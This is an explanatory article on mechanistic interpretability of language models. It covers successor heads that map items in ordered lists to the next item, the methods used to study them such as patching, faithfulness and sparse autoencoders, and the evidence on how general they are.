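# Successor heads and other language model mechanisms that held up across inputs

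## What it takes to call a mechanism general

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its answers by examining the numbers inside it. Much of the recent work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. It usually produces a mechanism, which is a claim that certain parts of a model, connected in a certain way, cause a certain behaviour. Many of these claims turned out to hold only for the kind of input on which researchers first tested them. Some held up much better, above all those about successor heads, components that turn an item in an ordered list into the next one ("Monday" into "Tuesday", "7" into "8"). Arithmetic is the standard contrast, because researchers looked for one procedure and found a collection of narrow rules.

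Telling general mechanisms from narrow ones is hard, partly because "general" can mean several things and partly because the usual measure of success does not test for any of them.

### From text to the next token

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words, numbers and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 or more. The prompt "5, 6, 7," typically splits into three numbers and three commas, and a competent model puts most of its probability on "8".

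Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most work on mechanisms uses the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. Each position in the text has a running sum, called the residual stream, that starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from this sum and adds its own output to it, so later layers can read everything that earlier layers have added.

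A layer has two kinds of component. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It passes the vector there through thousands of simple units called neurons and adds the result back. The MLP in the first layer, called MLP0, receives little information beyond the token itself and turns the token's embedding into a richer representation. Attention heads move information between positions. In "5, 6, 7," the model makes its prediction at the last comma. The comma contains no number, so some head has to bring information about the 7 to that position.

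What a head does splits into two parts. It computes a set of weights over the current position and the earlier ones, which fixes where it looks. Then it takes the vectors at those positions, multiplies each by a matrix that training has fixed, and adds the weighted sum to the current position:

output at position i = sum over j of A(i, j) × W_OV × x(j)

Here x(j) is the vector at position j, A(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and W_OV is the fixed matrix. Elhage and colleagues call the part that sets the weights the QK circuit and the part that sets what the head writes the OV circuit. Once a head puts its weight on the "7", what it writes depends only on the "7". A researcher can therefore calculate what a head would write for any token in the vocabulary without writing any prompts.

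After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one raw score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, and a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. Because the final vector is a sum that includes each head's output, we can calculate approximately how much a particular head adds to the logit of "8". The result is not exact because the model rescales the vector at the end.

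### Three explanations of one answer

Suppose a model completes "5, 6, 7," with "8". It may have memorised that 8 comes after 7, it may have a rule that adds one to any single digit, or it may have one increment rule that it uses for every ordered list it knows. All three would produce "8", so distinguishing between them requires prompts on which they would produce different answers.

| Prompt | Stored pair (7 gives 8) | Rule for single digits | One increment rule for all lists |
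|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, | silent | 5 | 5 |
| 17, 18, 19, | silent | silent | 20 |
| E, F, G, | silent | silent | H |
| Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, | silent | silent | Thursday |
| 3, 5, 7, | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last row is there as a warning. The right answer is 9, all three explanations predict 8, and a model that answers 9 is doing something that none of them describes. It is a good test of whether the model notices the step between items but no test at all of the question at hand. (A sensible experimenter also makes sure that "5, 6, 7, 8" does not occur earlier in the text, since the model could then simply copy.)

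A model could get the first four rows right even if the third explanation were false. It could have a digit rule, a separate rule for two-digit numbers, a list of letter pairs and a list of weekday pairs, and its answers to these prompts would be the same. Under the third explanation, the model records each item's place in its list, and one shared operation moves any such place forward by one. The model still needs memory, since it has to have learned the order of the weekdays. Because the third explanation describes what happens inside the model, testing it means intervening there.

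### Ablation and patching

Researchers usually picture the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from one node to another when the first node's output is part of the second's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges even in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of this graph that researchers claim produces the behaviour they are studying.

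Researchers can test whether a part of a model matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative, and measuring how much worse the model performs. The replacement can be zero or the part's average output over many prompts. Zero is the cruder choice because the part may never output it in normal use, so the model can break even if the part was unimportant.

Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's output with the saved value. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carried information about the landmark. Components that only detect an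 English sentence about a place have much the same output on both prompts, so swapping their outputs has little effect on the answer.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as three runs: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupt run on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant signal, and a patch run that copies one activation from either run into the other. Copying a corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while copying a clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can do the same job alone, testing them one at a time finds neither necessary, because the other head still does the job.

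The choice of corrupted prompt determines which parts of the model a patching experiment finds. For example, the clean prompt might be "5, 6, 7,". If the corrupted prompt is "2, 3, 4,", patching finds the parts that carry information about which number came last. If it is "9, 2, 7,", the last number is the same but the numbers are no longer in order, so patching finds the parts that detect a counting list. Both experiments are valid, but the "counting circuits" they find may have little in common.

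Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching is always done on a particular set of prompts, so its results don't justify claims about the model's behaviour outside that set. They advise exploring with narrow variations, then confirming on a wide range of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis mentions.

### What faithfulness measures

The usual score for a circuit is its faithfulness. Keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and ask how much of the behaviour is left:

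faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

The score is often a logit difference. For the counting prompt, it could be the logit of "8" minus the logit of "5", with replacement activations taken from the prompt "2, 3, 4,". If the full model scored 5, the fully ablated model −3 (because it is in effect answering the other prompt), and the circuit 3.8, faithfulness would be (3.8 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.85. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated one. Faithfulness can also fall outside this range, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. A circuit may outscore the full model if the ablation removed parts that were lowering the score.

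*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures completeness as well as faithfulness. The completeness test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. If the circuit includes everything that produces the behaviour, the behaviour should vanish.

Neither number shows what kind of computation the circuit performs. Faithfulness measures where the computation happens. Suppose each of the three explanations of "8" were true of a different model, and in each model one head did the work. A circuit containing that head could score equally well in all three models on "5, 6, 7,", because a lookup table is as faithful as a rule on prompts the table covers.

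Widening the prompt set isn't enough on its own to show that a mechanism is general. Suppose a model has one head for digits and an unrelated head for weekdays, and a researcher builds a prompt set that is half digits and half weekdays. Discovery methods typically score every edge on every prompt, average the scores, and keep the smallest set of top edges that reaches some target, commonly a faithfulness of 0.8. Both heads average well enough to be included, so the result is a single circuit that scores high on varied prompts but contains two narrow rules. Rai and colleagues object that averaging in the standard workflow treats all the examples as instances of the same computation, and that no later step checks whether they are.

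A transfer test can check whether a model uses the same mechanism to increment digits and weekdays. Researchers find a circuit on digits alone, measure its faithfulness on weekdays, and then do the reverse. Both scores would drop sharply in a model with a separate mechanism for each list. If the model used one increment rule, each circuit should work on the other's prompts, at least for the part of the task that the two lists share.

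Comparing circuits by edge overlap can be misleading as a substitute for testing whether they transfer. Edge overlap is the number of edges that both circuits contain, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two circuits of 400 edges with 200 in common have an overlap of 200/600, or a third, although each shares half its edges with the other. When a model has redundant routes for the same information, a search may keep one route on one run and another on the next, so the two circuits look different but compute the same thing. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term circuit non-uniqueness for the case where two different circuits are both faithful on the same prompts. Circuits can also have many edges in common and differ in the few that matter. Finally, overlap is symmetric but transfer is not, since a large circuit may handle a small circuit's prompts while the small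 circuit fails on the large circuit's prompts.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, argue that "these two models share a circuit" has no definite meaning until researchers say how they extracted the circuits and whether they compared edges or whole heads. That seems right, and it applies to a lot of older work that reports only one of the two.

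### General across what?

Calling a mechanism general can mean that it works across items, across prompts or across models, and evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

The table above tested generality across items, meaning whether the mechanism that takes 7 to 8 also takes 19 to 20 and Wednesday to Thursday. For an attention head, this depends mostly on the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to each item.

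A mechanism generalizes across prompts if it handles the same item in different contexts. The number 7 might appear in a comma-separated list, in "If this is 7, the next is", or at the start of the seventh paragraph of a numbered list, a hundred words before the next number. A head could increment every item in every list and still be useless in the third setting because it never attends to the number there. Where it attends depends on its QK circuit and the earlier components that feed it. Testing a head's weights alone can therefore show that it increments every item, but not whether it does so across prompts.

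A mechanism is general across models if other networks contain it too. This is independent of the other two kinds of generality. For example, many models have presumably learned that "Barack" often precedes "Obama", and that association may appear in every model even though it covers only one item.

The question of whether the same mechanisms form in different models goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on networks that classify images. The last of its three deliberately speculative claims was the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The essay acknowledged that its evidence for this was anecdotal. It explained why universality matters through an analogy with biology. If every species had cells with entirely different parts, studying cells in general would make little sense, and biologists would study a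 few important species instead. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named these heads, applies this reasoning to language models, arguing that if common representations form across models, research on small models is an easier way to learn about large ones, and if they don't, the field needs methods that work directly on large models.

Saying that two models have "the same" head also takes care, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect head 3 of layer 5 in one model to match head 3 of layer 5 in another, even when both have the same design and training data. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways components might correspond: they might perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to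 other components in similar ways, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. A functional match is the minimum, and alone it is a fairly weak finding, because two heads could both increment weekdays by quite different internal means.

Whether the component does only this job is a separate question. Olah and colleagues use the word polysemantic for neurons that respond to several unrelated things; their example responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Heads can be polysemantic as well. A head might apply a general increment rule to list items and do something unrelated in text without lists, in which case its name describes only one of its uses. If ablating the head makes the model worse at ordinary prose, the loss may come from the other job, so it would be a mistake to count it as evidence for the increment rule. Prompts designed around counting won't reveal that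 second job, so the only way to find it is to run the head on text chosen without counting in mind.

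## How a successor head turns an item into the next one

Successor heads came out of a study of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", which Gould, Ho and colleagues described in a LessWrong post before the successor heads paper. GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The researchers wrote one prompt for each day of the week and used the logit lens to convert each head's output directly into scores for tokens. Only head 9.1 (head 1 of layer 9, counting both from zero) ranked the correct day above the other six on every prompt.

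The head did this with, on average, only about 21% of its attention on the day named in the sentence. It also attended strongly to the marker at the start of the text, which did not help. When the researchers forced all of the head's attention onto the day, the model's answers improved. Adding five times the output vector for "tomorrow" to the residual stream just before layer 9 raised the head's attention to the day to 59%, and subtracting the same amount cut it to 3%. So the rest of the sentence affects how much the head attends to the day.

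The researchers then removed nearly all of the model, keeping MLP0, head 9.1, the MLP of layer 9 and head 10.3, which copies the day already named. They fixed both heads' attention on the day. This reduced model got all seven days right. Although they had built it only for weekdays, it also got eleven of the twelve months right, missing one because it answered " Aug" instead of " August". The intact model did badly on numbers, but an even simpler set-up gave the correct next number for 83 of the numbers from 1 to 100.

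The researchers fixed the attention by hand, so these results provide evidence about generality across items but little about generality across prompts. Fixing the attention on one token also made the problem much simpler, because the head then only multiplies that token's vector by a single matrix. The post ended by asking how one matrix could produce the next day, month and number.

### The path through the weights

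In the paper that followed (December 2023, presented at the ICLR conference in 2024), Gould and colleagues studied that matrix directly. They followed a token through four steps and wrote them as one product:

W_U × W_OV × MLP0(W_E)

The matrices in the product W_U W_OV W_E apply from right to left. W_E holds the token embeddings, W_OV is the head's fixed matrix, and W_U, the unembedding matrix, converts the result into logits. The product is a very large table with a column for each input token and a row for each output token, but researchers need only the few hundred rows and columns for tokens in ordered lists.

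The head could in principle read the raw embedding, but the weekday study had already given a reason to include MLP0 in the path. Switching off MLP0 hurt the predictions far more than switching off any other MLP, and the two heads needed little else from the early layers. The path is still a simplification, because it leaves out whatever the layers between MLP0 and the head add at the item's position and whatever later layers do with the head's output.

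The column for "Monday" starts with the embedding of "Monday". Passing this embedding through MLP0 and multiplying the result by W_OV gives a single vector. The score for each of the seven days is the dot product of that vector with the day's row in W_U. The numbers below are invented to show the typical pattern for "Monday" and "Thursday".

| Output token | Input "Monday" | Input "Thursday" |
|---|---|---|
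| Monday | 0.4 | −1.8 |
| Tuesday | 5.1 | −1.2 |
| Wednesday | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| Thursday | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Friday | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Saturday | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Sunday | 0.2 | 1.6 |

In the first column, "Tuesday" scores 2.4 higher than "Wednesday", so a head that put all its attention on "Monday" would make "Tuesday" about 11 times more likely relative to "Wednesday" (ignoring the final rescaling). This gap shrinks in proportion to the head's attention on the day. At 21%, as in GPT-2 Small, the gap falls to about 0.5 and the factor to about 1.7. A head can therefore have a perfect table and still contribute very little to an answer.

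The head might only pass on an increment that MLP0 has already made. In that case, MLP0 would turn "Monday" into something that already points to "Tuesday", and W_OV would not do the incrementing. Gould and colleagues tested this by unembedding MLP0's output without the head, and it predicted the successor for under 1% of the tokens. MLP0's output could still contain information about the successor, because the logit lens can miss information that a head can use. In the weekday study, the day itself never appeared among the top ten tokens when the researchers unembedded the input to head 9.1, even though the head was clearly using it.

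The weekday study suggested that a fixed matrix might increment an item by rotating it. If the twelve months were evenly spaced around a circle, a matrix that turned the circle by 30 degrees would take every month to the next one without storing twelve separate pairs. This would depend on how MLP0 arranges the items. Gould and colleagues traced much of that arrangement to mod-10 features, which are directions shared by tokens whose positions in an ordered list have the same last digit.

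### The bias towards later items

The "Thursday" column in the table shows a second pattern that Gould and colleagues found in real successor heads. "Friday" scores highest, but the other days after Thursday also score higher than the days before it. They call this general preference for later items a greater-than bias.

This means that "adds one" only approximately describes what the head does, since an exact increment would raise "Friday" and no other day. The bias also can't produce a successor by itself, because a head that only preferred larger numbers would favour 9 as readily as 8 after a 7. It is less clear why the bias exists. One guess is that it reflects ordinary text, where the number that follows a 7 in a list or a date range is more often larger than smaller. A head that favours later items would then be useful even when the next token is not the exact successor.

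### Scoring a head

To compare heads and models, Gould and colleagues collected eight ordered lists: numerals, number words ("one", "two"), ordinal words ("first", "second"), weekdays, weekday abbreviations, months, month abbreviations and letters. For each token in these lists, they checked whether the head's table gives the next item a higher logit than every other item in the same list. The head's successor score is the share of tokens for which it does. A successor head is one that scores above one half.

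The definition compares tokens only within one list, so a head is marked correct on "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than the other six days, even if an unrelated word scores higher than "Tuesday". This does happen. The weekday study found tokens unrelated to days among the top ten for head 9.1. The score also counts tokens rather than lists, and the list of numerals is by far the longest, so numerals weigh far more than weekdays and a head could pass on numerals alone. The threshold of one half is a convention, but a demanding one, because a head with no preference would almost never pick the right numeral out of a long list.

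By this definition successor heads are common. Gould and colleagues found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters from the GPT-2 (2019), Llama-2 (Meta, 2023), and Pythia (2023) families. The research group EleutherAI trained Pythia for studies like this one. Different developers trained the three families on different data, so an accident of one training run can't explain the result. In Pythia-1.4B the job is concentrated in head L12H0 (layer 12, head 0), which has a successor score eight times that of the next-highest head.

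GPT-2 Large is an exception because none of its heads scores above one half. Much smaller models have successor heads, so size can't be the reason. The model may split the job between several heads that each score below the threshold, or it may increment items in some other way, for example in its MLPs. The score can't distinguish these possibilities because it is calculated for one head at a time.

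If a researcher scores hundreds of heads on eight lists and keeps the best, its score may partly reflect luck or a fit to those particular lists. To check for this, Gould and colleagues used Roman numerals, a list that played no part in the choice. The successor heads of Pythia models with at least a billion parameters pass this test, but the head the researchers tested in Meta's original Llama-7B, released in early 2023, does not.

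The Pythia result is the paper's best evidence that the larger models' heads do more than recall the items researchers used to select them. It doesn't prove that the head works out the order of Roman numerals by itself, since MLP0 must first have learned that "IV" stands for four. For the same reason, a failure could come from either MLP0 or the head. Roman numerals are also an awkward test because "I" is both a numeral, followed by "II", and a letter, followed by "J". The head's table is computed from the token alone, so it has one column for "I" and no context to show which list is meant.

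### Anthropic's replication

In September 2024, Emmanuel Ameisen and Joshua Batson of Anthropic repeated the search in an 18-layer model and published the result in *Circuits Updates* (2024). Anthropic asked readers to treat it as preliminary. Ameisen and Batson changed the method by running whole sequences through the model and saving the residual stream after the first MLP, which also includes the raw embedding and the output of the first layer's heads. They also included Roman numerals in the lists from the start. They counted a token as correct only if its successor scored higher than the items in all the lists, which is a harder test than comparing it only with items in its own list.

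The top head still mapped about 80% of the items to their successors, and the second about 60%. The full table for the top head showed why the scores fall short of 100%. After "1", the head boosts "2" most, but it also boosts "two", "second" and "February", and to a lesser extent "3" and "4". It almost always suppresses earlier items in the same list, which matches the greater-than bias. The second head makes similar errors, mixing up numerals with number words and days with months, but rarely numbers with dates. So these heads partly compute an item's position, such as second place, and only loosely track which list it belongs to.

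Ameisen and Batson then asked whether the same patterns recur across the whole model. They turned each head's table into one row, stacked the rows of all the heads, and applied independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for a set of patterns, as statistically independent of each other as possible, such that every row is a weighted mix of them. One pattern was succession, with some confusion between related lists. Another was copying an item to itself, and a few others promoted a whole category, such as any small number in any form. The heads with the highest scores also had the largest weights on the succession pattern. This agreement between the two methods is reassuring, although both start from the same tables, so a flaw in the tables would affect both.

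Removing the heads is a stronger check. Anthropic gave the model full sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5", replaced each head's output in turn with its average, and measured how far the logit of the correct next item fell. The three heads with the highest weights on the succession pattern ranked first, third and fifth by this measure. The heads ranked second and fourth are in layers 3 and 5, well before the top successor heads in layers 10, 11 and 13. They may affect where later heads attend, or provide input to later MLPs. A table of what each head writes directly into the output would not show either effect.

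Attribution estimates the effect of every ablation at once from the model's gradients, so it takes far less compute than ablating heads one by one. It picked the same top head as the other methods, but beyond that Ameisen and Batson found surprisingly little agreement with any of them. Researchers who use attribution alone to look for successor heads in a new model will probably find the strongest one and miss some of the others.

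### What researchers have tried since

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small independently and at about the same time. On their own version of the score, it reached 87% for numerals from 1 to 97 and 91% for number words. They also worked out how the head finds the right item, using prompts that mixed the sequence with other words, such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." Head 4.4 links neighbouring members of a sequence, but only when they are in order. It responded to months in order and ignored shuffled numerals. Head 7.11 brings that information to the end of the text, and head 9.1 then attends mostly to the latest item.

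But Lan and colleagues doubt that head 9.1 does the incrementing. Removing it from the circuit cut performance by 35% on numerals, 28% on number words and 43% on months, while removing the layer 9 MLP cut performance by more than 90%. Under the logit lens, the right answer usually appeared only after that MLP. They conclude that the MLP mostly computes the next item, and that the head may only boost it or act as a backup.

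According to the weekday study, the same MLP instead lowers the score of the day already named, so that the successor written by head 9.1 can score highest. This accounts for much of the later evidence. An MLP runs after the heads in its layer, so if head 9.1 wrote "Tuesday" and the MLP then removed "Monday", the answer would emerge exactly where Lan and colleagues saw it. Their performance measure is the logit of the right answer minus that of the last item in the sequence, so anything that suppresses the last item would look vital. Both accounts could be partly true, but the head's table shows an increment before the MLP runs, which is hard to reconcile with the head being only a backup.

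In Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues found a similar head, 20.17. It scored 33%, compared with an average of 0.46% across all heads, and removing it cut performance on numerals by 57%. Its score is below Gould and colleagues' threshold, but the two teams scored heads on different lists, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Successor heads also emerge at similar points in training across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, according to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). This is consistent with the models forming these heads for a common reason, though all of the models belong to one family.

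*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) generalises the method with MAPS, a framework that treats every head as a table of scores between pairs of tokens, much like the successor table. MAPS measures how strongly a head carries out any operation a researcher specifies, and it can also start from a head and list its main operations. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B it identified prominent operations for 62% of the heads. In smaller models a single head tends to hold more relations, so the label "successor head" may not describe everything a head does.

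In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the head is the right unit to study. They trained a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M, with about 6,000 much simpler heads in place of the original 12. Each simple head can write in only one direction, and only 64 are active on any token. One of them attends to the previous number and predicts the next. He and colleagues present it as a cleaner version of the known successor head, but their example involves only numbers, so it doesn't show whether one simple head also handles days and months. They also found that about a quarter of the simple heads were spread across several of the original heads. If GPT-2 Large splits succession in this way, scoring heads one at a time would miss it.

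The most sceptical result comes from *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026). Xu gave 118 short sequences of days, months, ordinal words and numbers to three models with about a billion active parameters each (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of its many "expert" sub-networks). Each model got between 76% and 81% right. In each model, Xu ablated the five heads that attended most strongly to the latest item relative to other positions, and compared the damage with that from ablating five random heads in the same layers.

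| Model | Drop after ablating the five chosen heads (percentage points) | Drop for random heads, average of ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 38 | 21 |
| OLMo 1B | 81 | 58 |
| OLMoE | 2 | 21 |

In OLMoE, a different group of heads that attend to the previous token mattered far more, and ablating them caused a 58-point drop. Xu concludes that models can solve the same task with different circuits, and that researchers need to work out the circuit separately for each model.

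That may well be true of whole circuits, but the experiment provides little evidence about successor heads in Gould and colleagues' sense. Xu chose heads by which tokens they attend to, whereas the successor score depends on what they write. Many heads attend to the current token without incrementing anything. In OLMo all five chosen heads are in the first layer, so they cannot read MLP0's output, which the path described above requires. The random comparison shows the same problem, since removing almost any five heads from that layer does great damage. A fairer test would compute each head's successor table in all three models, ablate the highest scorers and check whether the model can still predict Tuesday from Monday.

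## The number features that successor heads read, and where they stop

A successor head uses one matrix to take "7" to "8" and "April" to "May". If the MLP0 outputs for "4", "four" and "April" shared a component for being fourth in a sequence, one operation on that component could work for all three, whereas if every token had an unrelated vector, the matrix would have to store each successor separately.

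### Position plus list

Gould and colleagues proposed that MLP0's output for a list token is the sum of two vectors. One depends only on the token's position in its list, and the other only on which list it belongs to. "April" is then fourth place plus months, and "four" is fourth place plus number words. Write v(t) for MLP0's output on token t, and P and L for two matrices that extract the position part and the list part:

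v(t) = P v(t) + L v(t)

The equation alone claims very little, since anyone can split a vector into two pieces in endless ways. The claim is that parts from different tokens can be recombined. The position part of "four" plus the list part of "January" should give the vector for "April":

P v("four") + L v("January") ≈ v("April")

Gould's team trained two matrices, P and L, on pairs of tokens so that the position part of one token plus the list part of the other gave the right third token. On pairs kept out of the training, the recombined vector identified the right token with an accuracy of 1.00. The matrices also carried over almost perfectly to Roman numerals.

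A recombined vector for "April" should also work as an input to the successor head, which should then output "May". Accuracy on this test was lower, at 0.90 on the held-out pairs and 0.125 for Roman numerals.

The first drop is modest, but the second is a problem for the idea of one shared position code. The successor heads of the larger Pythia models can increment Roman numerals when given the ordinary vector for "IV". The position part that P extracts from a Roman numeral is enough to identify the right place in a list, but the head rarely produces the right successor from it. So P has probably missed most of what the head uses. This can happen because P was trained only to identify the token, which is easier than giving the head an input it can increment.

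The additive picture explains one of the odder findings about these heads. A matrix acts on each part of a sum separately, so every score is the sum of a contribution from the position part and one from the list part. The invented numbers below show what this predicts for the input "1".

| Output token | From the position part (first place) | From the list part (numerals) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
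| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| second | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| February | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| March | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"2" gets the highest score because only it receives both contributions, but the scores of "second", "February" and "3" also go up. Anthropic's replication found the same result in a different model. According to the replication, two of the extracted patterns fit the proposal. One moves to the next position but loses some of the information about which list it is in, and the other keeps the list but loses information about the item.

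### Finding the features

P and L show that MLP0's output contains information about position, but they don't show what form it takes. To find out, Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train to break a model's vectors into simpler pieces. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them:

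x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ, with most of the weights equal to zero

Training penalises the autoencoder for errors in the rebuilt vector and for using many features at once. The second penalty pushes it towards features that recur across many inputs. Researchers don't specify which features it should find. This is its main advantage here, because a researcher looking for a counting feature will often find something that resembles one.

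The features that mattered for incrementing followed the last digit of a token's position. A feature that was active on "7" also tended to be active on "17", "27" and "seventh". These are called mod-10 features, because 7, 17 and 27 all leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 10. The paper found that tokens with the same last digit shared their most important feature in 58.5% of cases. Two tokens would rarely share one by chance, given how many features an autoencoder has, but a clean code with ten features would give a figure close to 100%. Some of the shortfall may come from the method, because an autoencoder can split one underlying feature into several near-duplicates.

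The second method was a linear probe, a simple classifier with one direction for each of the ten possible last digits. It takes the dot product of a token's vector with each direction and picks the digit with the highest result. Unlike the autoencoder, it learns from labelled examples, in this case tokens written in digits. Its directions matched the autoencoder's mod-10 features with a cosine similarity of 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Random directions in a space with a thousand or more dimensions almost always score close to 0, so the two methods had found similar features.

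When tested on 102 tokens that were not in its training data and contain no digits, the probe gave the correct last digit of the position for 94 (92%), where guessing would get about 10%. This is strong evidence that numerals and words share a code, because the probe was trained on numerals and also worked on words. But it is only evidence about what MLP0 supplies. It does not show that the head uses this information, since a probe can pick up information that no later part of the model uses.

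Some MLP0 neurons show the same structure directly. Their activity rises and falls with a period of ten as the input numeral increases.

Ten is a natural period for a model trained on text with numbers written in base ten, because a number's last digit determines the last digit of its successor. Gould and colleagues compared ten with other moduli and kept ten. Later work found shorter and longer periods alongside it, so the choice now looks less special. A number's remainders on division by 2 and by 5 together determine its last digit (7, for example, is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 5), so a model that represented only those two remainders would still appear to have mod-10 features.

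### Turning "fifth" into "seventh"

If the head really uses the mod-10 features, editing them should change its answer in a predictable way. Call the feature for last digit 5 f₅, the one for last digit 7 f₇, and MLP0's output for "fifth" x. The edit removes one feature and adds the other, in suitable amounts a and b:

x′ = x − a f₅ + b f₇

Because the head is linear once its attention is fixed, its scores for the edited vector are the old scores plus two corrections. With M standing for the product W_U W_OV:

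M x′ = M x − a M f₅ + b M f₇

The old scores, M x, rank "sixth" highest. The second term removes the boost for sixth place in every list, which had raised "six", "16" and "June" as well as "sixth". The third term adds a boost for eighth place in every list, raising "eight", "18" and "August" as well as "eighth". The edit doesn't change the part of x that marks it as an ordinal word, so "eighth" is the only token that gets both the new boost and the old preference for ordinal words. The head does output "eighth".

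The researchers ran edits like this across whole lists. For the numerals from 20 to 29, the head gave the predicted answer 89% of the time when the target digit was larger than the original one. For months, the rate under the same condition was 53%, which is much better than chance with twelve possible months, but nearly half of the edits failed.

Edits that replace a digit with a smaller one, about half of those possible, tend to fail. For example, suppose the feature for 5 is removed from the representation of "35" and the feature for 2 is added. If this turned 35 into 32, the head's top prediction would be "33", but it is "43". The head's greater-than bias causes this by lowering the scores of numbers that come before the input. The edit raises the scores of all numbers ending in 3, but the bias lowers those of 3, 13, 23 and 33, which leaves 43 as the nearest candidate.

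This result suggests that the head combines two biases, one toward a certain last digit and one toward numbers slightly larger than the input, and that it probably doesn't add one to a stored number. For ordinary inputs, this combination gives the right answer. For example, the next number after 35 that ends in 6 is 36. It would also handle carrying without a separate mechanism, since the next number after 39 that ends in 0 is 40.

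### Weekdays, letters and two of the months

Successor heads increment weekdays and letters, but replacing one digit's mod-10 feature with another's does not produce the expected new successor for "Monday" or "C". So the heads have some way of incrementing "Monday" to "Tuesday" that these edits don't affect, and the evidence for mod-10 features doesn't cover two of the lists that gave successor heads their reputation for generality.

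Edits also fail for January and December, though they work for many of the other months. December's successor is the first month, so the bias towards later items works against the right answer there, but this doesn't explain the failure for January. A code based on last digits also can't distinguish all twelve months, because January shares a last digit with November and December shares one with February. Something else must tell these months apart, and editing the last digit leaves it unchanged.

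When all its attention is on the day, head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small gets all seven weekdays right, including the step from Sunday back to Monday. As with December, a combination of "ends in the right digit" and "comes later" can't produce that step.

### Is the head a lookup table?

The head could also be a lookup table with some regularities in it. Its matrix contains hundreds of thousands of trained numbers, and the ordered lists contain only a few hundred tokens, so it could easily store "Monday gives Tuesday" and "C gives D" as separate facts. We would expect the failures above if the head had a digit rule for numerals, a weaker version of it for months, and stored pairs for the rest.

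Roman numerals are weaker evidence against memorisation than they first appear. The researchers excluded them when choosing heads, but the model's training data still included them. "IV" is followed by "V" many times in millions of documents, so the model could have memorised that pair along with the others.

The "fifth" edit also does not rule out that the head is a pure lookup table. If the edit moved the vector for "fifth" close to the vector for "seventh", a table with an entry that takes "seventh" to "eighth" would also return "eighth". The successful edits mostly show that MLP0 arranges its outputs in a regular way, which both explanations allow.

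The best evidence against a pure lookup table is an edit that failed. The edit was meant to change 35 to 32, but the head then produced "43". A table would have produced "33" if the edit had worked, or "36" if it still used the original token. To produce "43", the head has to respond separately to the last digit and to the rough size of the number, and combine these two partial signals, which no single table entry would contain.

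The probe result also suggests that the model uses a shared position code rather than memorising each pair separately. Memorising pairs would not require a common direction for "seven" and "7", although a model might learn one anyway because people use the two words in similar sentences. The strongest counterevidence is the figure of 0.125 for Roman numerals, which suggests that the head handles at least one list in a way that the shared position code doesn't capture.

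The evidence best fits a mixture of mechanisms. The head applies a shared rule to the last digit of numerals and number-like words, and this rule also works, imperfectly, for most months. Weekdays and letters get their successors through either stored pairs or their own code. The third explanation in the first section, one increment rule for every ordered list, is therefore too strong.

### Circles for days and months

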